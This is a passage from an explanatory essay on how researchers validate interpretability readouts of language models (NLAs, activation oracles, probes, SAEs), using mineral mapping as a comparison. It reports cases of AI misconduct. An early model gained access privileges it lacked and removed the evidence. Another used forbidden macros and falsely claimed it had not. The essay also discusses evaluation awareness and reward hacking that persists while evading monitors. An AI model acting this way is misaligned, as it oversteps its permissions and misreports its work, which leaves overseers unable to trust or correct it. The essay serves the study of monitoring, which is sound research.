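Adding a direction made from the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt (the model's background instructions) contains a formula that rewards even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and added the resulting difference to the activation at a single token. Odd answers became more common, and a random change had less effect. But the original behaviour depends on small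 details of the prompt and doesn't seem to be reproducible with the public version of the model.

These experiments suggest that words such as "mouse" and "penalty" mean roughly the same to the reconstructor as to a human reader, which is some evidence against private codes, at least for those words. The experiments are weaker evidence that the original descriptions were true, because a strong enough push towards "mouse" could displace whatever the model had been planning.

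A claim about why a model did something implies what it would have done without that cause, and researchers can check that directly. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a set of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and asked again. If the answer changed, the square had influenced it. They then asked a judge to work out from the NLA's description alone whether the square had influenced the answer.

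Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 steps of NLA training, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements to their NLA raised them. They also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several tools that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If they are right, a readout that explains an action deserves less trust than one that describes what the model is processing.

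### Measuring suspicion of a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model represents that it is being tested. It matters because a model that detects a safety test may behave better in the test than in ordinary use. Nobody can observe evaluation awareness directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three comparisons in which they expected it to differ.

For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated a description of the activation at each. A separate model graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one description referred to a test. The table summarises the three comparisons.

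| Comparison | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with real use | More awareness in tests | Over 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 tests, against 4% of real coding sessions |
| Adding a direction for "being tested" to the activations, or subtracting it | More awareness when added, less when subtracted | As predicted in all six tests |
| Original test prompts with more realistic versions | Less awareness in the realistic versions | Equal or lower in all 11 tests, with several differences small enough to be chance |

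In seven of those ten tests, the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic reports that the NLA indicated awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

Two of the authors also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because one mistaken flag in 50 is enough to misclassify a transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions at random, it would flag

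1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 0.78,

or 78% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. The real coding sessions are better evidence. The grader flagged only 2 of 50, so its error rate on ordinary descriptions must be far below 3%. With so few sessions, though, the true rate for transcripts could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. This makes the 5% threshold a rough one, although a test at 26% is clearly above it.

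The method also misses cases. In the blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The 50 tokens came from responses thousands of tokens long, so most were far from the written suspicion. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to it didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the percentages to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly or how often the model believes it is being tested.

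### Other explanations for the pattern

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect when a model is aware of being evaluated but doesn't write it. The three results fit that conclusion, but the readouts might also change as predicted if they reflected only the style of the prompt. Test prompts tend to be tidy and self-contained, with lettered options or a standard task format, while real requests are messier. A readout that reflected only style would therefore distinguish tests from real use whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

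The realistic versions don't rule this out. One original prompt is a chemistry problem with four lettered answers. The rewritten version begins "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound" and ends with thanks. The changes make the situation more believable and the style less like an exam, so both explanations predict fewer signs of awareness.

Some of the descriptions that counted as aware also refer to format, such as "Consistent with swebench task format". Recognising a format may be how a model detects that it is being tested. But a model can also represent that a text looks like a benchmark because this helps it predict the next word, without representing anything about its own situation or behaving differently as a result.

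Researchers have found this problem with linear probes. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes on Llama-3.1-8B and warns that a probe's accuracy may reflect the layout of benchmark prompts instead of an understanding of the context. The study covers only linear probes on one fairly small model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes a more encouraging result by Devbunova, who recovered a genuine signal of context by training a probe on pairs of prompts in which format and context vary separately. Format therefore doesn't always fully explain a probe's accuracy, but researchers have to design experiments that separate its effect from that of context.

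The same design would work for NLAs. Researchers could write real requests and tests in both conversational and exam-like formats, then compare the four groups to see whether the readouts depend on the format or on whether the input is really a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a related control on real traffic that safety filters had flagged as harmful, whose subject matter resembles that of many safety tests. Measured test awareness stayed low. This makes it unlikely that the NLA is simply reacting to harmful topics, but it doesn't rule out a reaction to benchmark formats.

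A mention of testing in a readout may also reflect the topic of the conversation, rather than a belief by the model that it is being tested. Both flagged coding sessions were about designing evaluations, so we would expect the model to represent the idea of a test either way.

Topic could also explain the result of adding a direction. The researchers made the direction by subtracting the model's activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt that told the model it was being tested. An NLA can often name a concept added to an activation, so a description that mentions tests after "testing" is added is mainly evidence that the NLA is sensitive to the concept. Subtracting the direction was more informative. In safety tests where the model wrote about its suspicions, both the readouts and the written suspicions declined as the researchers subtracted more, which links the direction to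 something the model does. They could check this in only three of the nine safety tests, because the other six had almost no signs of awareness to begin with.

A single direction can also depend on the wording of the prompts used to make it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that directions for evaluation awareness made from different phrasings of the idea were much less alike than directions made from one phrasing with different sets of examples. Models may still represent being tested, but a score based on one direction partly measures the experimenter's wording. Repeating the experiment with several phrasings would show how much this matters for the NLA.

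Finally, the verbalizer might draw the conclusion itself. It began as a copy of the target model, so it can probably recognise a safety test. If an activation represented only an engineer, an affair and an imminent shutdown, the verbalizer could add the suspicion that the scenario is a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than when researchers ask the target model a follow-up question, because the verbalizer receives one activation and not the whole conversation. They call this speculation and accept that a verbalizer could in principle describe things that aren't in the activation.

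Another experiment by Bazzani and Mossing has the same ambiguity. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify traits such as a writer's native language or the period in which a book was written. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when given the NLA's descriptions than when given the text. This is good evidence that descriptions can contain information a model doesn't report when asked. But the target model might have represented either the trait itself or only clues from which the verbalizer inferred it.

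### The same words in a different state

The best way to tell whether a readout reflects the model's state or just the text is to keep the text the same and change the state. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes an attempt to do this with activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers gave the target model, Qwen 3 32B, two versions of each puzzle, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They then copied neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from its reasoning about the complete version into its reasoning about the incomplete one.

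The oracle received activations from identical words in two conditions, one where the model had all the facts and one where it had difficulty without them. When asked whether the model was missing information, the oracle gave the same answer for both conditions in 53 of 54 cases. When nothing was missing, it still said something was 59% of the time. This suggests that the oracle relied on the words, although the activations at those tokens may not have represented the missing fact at all, in which case no tool could have found it there. A probe trained to distinguish the two conditions would help show which explanation is right.

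The researchers did make that comparison in a test of sycophancy, using questions on which the model changed its answer to agree with the user. They measured how often each tool ranked a sycophantic response above an ordinary one; guessing would score 50%. The oracle scored about 60% at best, while a simple probe on the same activations scored 77%. The probe's score is probably too high because the researchers tested it on its own training examples, but it still suggests that the activations contained more information than the oracle reported.

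Many of the oracle's answers were also too vague to check. When asked about the model's reasoning on varied problems, it gave generic answers 49.4% of the time, such as that the model was "uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any arithmetic problem. Other answers were specific but wrong, such as one that described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA" when the problem was about seating plates in a circle. When the researchers asked about political topics on which Chinese models give false answers, the oracle did about as well or better without activations, because it had started as a copy of a Qwen model whose weights already contained the facts.

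The oracle did detect a pirate-like direction that the researchers had added, even when it was too faint to visibly change the model's writing. It also did better than a text-only model at choosing among four possible reasons for a change of approach, though there were only 15 questions. The researchers accept that they may have used oracles for the wrong things, and they expect better training to help. NLAs avoid the problem of leading questions, but they also make it hard to distinguish the model's state from the surrounding text.

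### Whether error rates carry over

Anthropic warns that the confabulation found in claims about the text could extend to claims about the model's reasoning. But the rates Lek and colleagues measured can't be applied directly to claims about reasoning, because their measure checks claims only against the text. It would count a true statement about an unwritten suspicion as unsupported, because the text contains no evidence of it.

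Claims about suspicion could be more reliable than the average claim, because a suspicion that lasts through a whole response is more like a theme than a detail, and descriptions are more reliable about themes. But these claims could also be less reliable, because getting the topic wrong lowers a description's reconstruction score, while a false remark about the model's attitude may make little difference to it.

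The figures from real use are more relevant than error rates for claims about the text. If the model hardly ever suspects a test in ordinary conversations, the NLA wrongly reports such a suspicion in fewer than 1% of them. But false claims are usually related to the context. The NLA gave the wrong source for a passage about Korean history, and it might also wrongly report a suspicion of being tested when a passage looks like a test. The false-alarm rate could therefore be much higher for test-like text than for everyday conversations.

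If the NLA flags a share F of transcripts and wrongly flags a share f of those in which the model suspects nothing, at most f/F of its flags are false. For SWE-bench Verified, F is 0.26. At most 15% of the flags are false if f is 0.04, as in the real coding sessions, and up to 77% could be if f is 0.20. To measure f properly, researchers would need test-like prompts that the model takes to be real, but they can't confirm that it does. The comparison of four groups would at least show how much of the 26% disappears when real requests have the same format.

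### Readouts in current use

Developers already use these tools despite the uncertainty. Bazzani and Mossing describe NLAs as common in audits before a model's release. While Claude Opus 4.8 was still in training, NLAs helped researchers spot apparent reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain access privileges it didn't have and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

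In another training transcript, the same model was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line saying it hadn't. According to the NLA's descriptions, the line was a trick to mislead a grader. The transcript alone shows that the line is false, and the readout adds only a motive. The auditors would still have found misconduct if the readout were wrong. They would rely on the tool much more if the readout were the only sign of misconduct.

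The NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to cover more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over longer stretches so that one description could cover many tokens. When Qwen3-8B had made up a result for a broken tool, signs of the invention became easier to detect as the stretch grew, up to the length of the invented passage. But a secret word that the model represented mainly at the start of its reply became harder to find. A monitor that averages over long stretches may therefore catch lasting states but miss brief ones.

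Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into monitoring because a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness as poorly understood in its *Technical primer* (2026). At this level of reliability, an alert is a good reason to examine the transcript, search the training data and rerun the model under changed conditions. The absence of an alert is much less informative,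 since in the blackmail test the NLA missed suspicions that the model had written down.

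## How a model's internals differ from a rock as a thing to be identified

Better training may reduce the errors of tools such as NLAs, but part of the difficulty of checking them comes from the model they describe. A language model differs from a rock in whether its contents have an independent definition, whether their presence matters, what researchers can do to it, and how it changes. Only one of these differences makes readouts easier to validate than mineral maps.

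### Whether there is one right answer

Mineralogists define a mineral by its chemical composition and crystal structure. Neither depends on a spectrum, so quartz is still quartz at wavelengths where it has no bands. X-ray diffraction can show that a spectroscopist was wrong. Some boundaries between minerals are set by convention, such as those along the continuous range from magnesium-rich to iron-rich olivine, but a laboratory can measure where on the range a grain lies.

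The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have no such independent definition. Suppose a model's activations contain a direction d whenever the text is about dogs, and d + r when it is about golden retrievers, where d and r are perpendicular and have length 1. One SAE could use d and r as its features. For a golden retriever, both have strength 1, so the sparsity term is 2λ. Another SAE could use d and the combined direction d + r, which has length √2. The combined feature alone represents a golden retriever, so the sparsity term is 1.41λ.

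The two SAEs can reconstruct the activations equally well. Training favours the second because its penalty is smaller, even though its "dog" feature does not activate for golden retrievers. Every golden retriever is a dog, so r never occurs without d, and therefore no activation can show which pair of directions is the real one.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a complete analysis of a network leaves only one explanation, using networks small enough to list the candidates. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check for "only the first" and "only the second" and accept either.

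Méloux and colleagues tried two common ways of finding out how the network does it:

- They looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers without the rest, and then for logical steps that fit each circuit's activations. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each.
- They started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could carry out the steps. To test each match, they changed the neurons' activations and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

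Most of these 45,000-plus explanations are incompatible with one another. A spectrum can also fit many mineral mixtures, but only because it contains too little information, and a sample can supply the rest. Méloux and colleagues already had every weight of their network and could run it on any input. To narrow down the explanations, they would have needed a stricter definition of a correct one, though preferring the simplest didn't single one out.

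These networks are tiny, and the result may not apply to language models. The evidence on size is mixed. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks lowered the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four tasks.

Some of the variety may also be superficial. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that circuits with different parts can perform the same computation, although the circuits examined in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable. In larger models, circuits often change when researchers resample the data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) cautions that this instability could come from noise and doesn't prove that there is no single answer.

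Méloux and colleagues accept that uniqueness may not always matter. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. An auditor could likewise accept any explanation that predicts what a model will do, but explanations that give the same predictions on every tested input may give different ones on a new input, and an audit is mostly about situations nobody has tested.

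Validation is easier for properties that people can define without the tool, such as whether a text is in French or whether a planted rule uses a car's price. It is harder than for minerals mainly when a readout is supposed to reveal a model's own concepts or the steps of its reasoning.

### Information a model has but doesn't use

If diffraction shows that a rock contains olivine, a map that reported olivine there was right. A probe can also be right that information is present in a model's activations, yet still mislead an auditor about the model's behaviour.

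Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared what models represent with what they answer. The study used six open base models, which have learned only to predict text, and their post-trained versions, which developers have trained further to act as assistants. The models have 4 to 12 billion parameters. They judged whether German texts were by a person or an AI, and Laubrock scored both their answers and probes on their activations by

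d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human one, and z converts it to standard deviations of a normal distribution. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives about 1, and a negative d′ means that human texts tend to get higher "AI" scores than AI texts.

The median d′ of the probes was 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' answers were mostly close to chance, and some were well below it, such as those of post-trained Qwen3 8B, which had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments. Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average. The probes' success is weak evidence about the models, since a classifier that used only word frequencies in the texts did at least as well.

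On negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes on all six base models scored 4.54, the highest the test could measure. The table gives the d′ of the models' own answers.

| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
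| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

An auditor with only the probe results could not have distinguished the Apertus base model, which tended to rank the statements backwards, from the Qwen3 base model, which ranked them perfectly. (The Gemma base models are less certain cases, because they gave less than a third of their probability to the two permitted answers.)

One explanation for such gaps is a badly placed threshold. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a small model that answered yes to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion was valid, although half were invalid. Probes recovered the right verdict with a score of 0.96. The model's preference for "yes" was usually stronger when the conclusion was valid, but it was always strong enough to produce that answer. Laubrock points out that a threshold can't explain a negative d′, because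 moving the threshold affects every text equally and leaves the order of the texts unchanged.

A training experiment suggests another cause. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. Adding the judgments raised d′ on the newspaper segments from −0.06 to 2.18 but lowered it on the chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58. Features that indicate AI writing in news tend to indicate human writing in chats, and the model had learned to treat them as signs of AI writing in both. Probes could still identify the AI chats about as well as before, so the small amount of extra training had changed how the model used the information but had little effect on what information was available.

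To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the model's internals. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer falsely and studied it with an accurate truth probe. They ranked SAE features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones.

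The contrast was weaker with features chosen on half of the statements and tested on the rest (12.2% against 8.5%). Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model was using some of what the probe detected. The experiment covers one layer of one model.

Which layer researchers examine also matters. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe could best identify a conversation partner's expertise at layer 8, but altering that information began to affect the model's behaviour only near layer 36.

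Unused information can still be useful to a monitor if it reliably accompanies the behaviour of interest. The gap also isn't universal, since for ordinary facts the OLMo 2 base model's answers (1.79) were not far below its probe (2.15). But a readout meant to explain behaviour is harder to validate than a mineral map, because researchers must find the information and also show that the model uses it.

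### What researchers learn by changing a model

Researchers can copy a model, read every weight, and run it twice on the same input with a single number changed between runs. Planetary scientists mostly experiment on stand-ins, such as the meteorite powder that Zhang's team darkened with a laser. Hayabusa2 fired a projectile into Ryugu, but nobody can repeat the asteroid's history without the solar wind to see what difference it made.

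This allows very specific tests. Suppose a model is calculating 4 × (1 + 2) = 12, and a readout indicates that a particular activation contains the sum in brackets. Researchers can replace that activation with the corresponding one from a run on 5 × (3 + 4). If the readout is right, the model's answer should change to 4 × 7 = 28. Random damage would be very unlikely to produce that number, which isn't the answer to either problem.

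Laubrock used the same method to find where training had corrected the answers about negated statements, and the location differed between Apertus and OLMo 2. For Apertus, Laubrock copied activations at layer 16 into the base model from the published version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. Copying activations from the tokens after the statement raised d′ from −0.87 to 4.15, the maximum for this smaller test, while copying those from the statement itself had no effect. In OLMo 2, the statement's own activations accounted for 82% of the improvement at layer 12.

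An intervention can show that a state affects the output under the conditions tested, but not what the state means. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 features that ranked high on both lists, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features influenced the answers, but anyone who had labelled them "deception" and expected the model to be honest without them would have been wrong. Editing an NLA's description to steer a model has the same limitation.

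A successful intervention also doesn't show where a computation happens. By layer 16, the activations at the tokens after the statement already contain information from it, so copying them also transfers the results of earlier steps. The altered model may also behave in ways that neither original does. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the tuned version had −0.04. A hybrid with the first eight layers of the tuned version and the rest of the base model had −0.50.

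When an intervention has no effect, the model may not use the information, other components may have compensated for the change, or the intervention may have failed. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to change a model's answer by pushing its activations along a probe's direction. A check of the method failed, so the researchers followed their advance plan and drew no conclusion.

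Interventions don't solve the problem of uniqueness either, since all 159 matches in the XOR network passed the intervention test. But they make validation easier, and are probably the greatest advantage interpretability researchers have over planetary scientists. If a readout implies a definite prediction about a change, researchers can find out within minutes whether it is wrong, and can repeat the test on as many inputs as they like.

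### Training against a readout

Measuring an asteroid's spectrum doesn't change the asteroid, and copying a model's activations doesn't change the model. The difficulty begins when developers use a readout as a training signal, for example by penalising a model whenever a probe detects misconduct. Training then favours any change that lowers the penalty, so the model may stop misbehaving, or it may continue in a way the probe no longer detects.

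*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that penalising a model when a probe or judge model flagged reward hacking made these monitors less accurate, and the hacking persisted. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The absence of an alarm after such training is therefore much weaker evidence that a model isn't reward hacking than it would be before the training.

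Training a model against a probe doesn't always teach it to evade the probe. *Features as Rewards* (2026) ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which training could not alter, and added constraints to keep the model's text natural. The model learned the intended behaviour instead of evading the probe, though the paper acknowledges that longer training might change this.

A readout can also become less accurate when nobody has trained against it. Laubrock applied probes from the base models to the post-trained versions, and vice versa. The average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 on the tokens of the texts, but it reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network at the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms. Researchers can correct for this by refitting the probe with labelled examples, much as the Hayabusa2 team recalibrated its spectrometer. Training against a readout is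 harder to correct for, because it may leave behind just the cases of misconduct that researchers can't recognise and label.

This makes validation harder than it is for rocks, but developers can avoid much of the problem by reserving some readouts for testing. They would also need to avoid choosing between versions of a model based on those readouts. Repeatedly keeping the version whose readout shows the fewest problems favours models with problems the readout misses, even if no version was trained against it.
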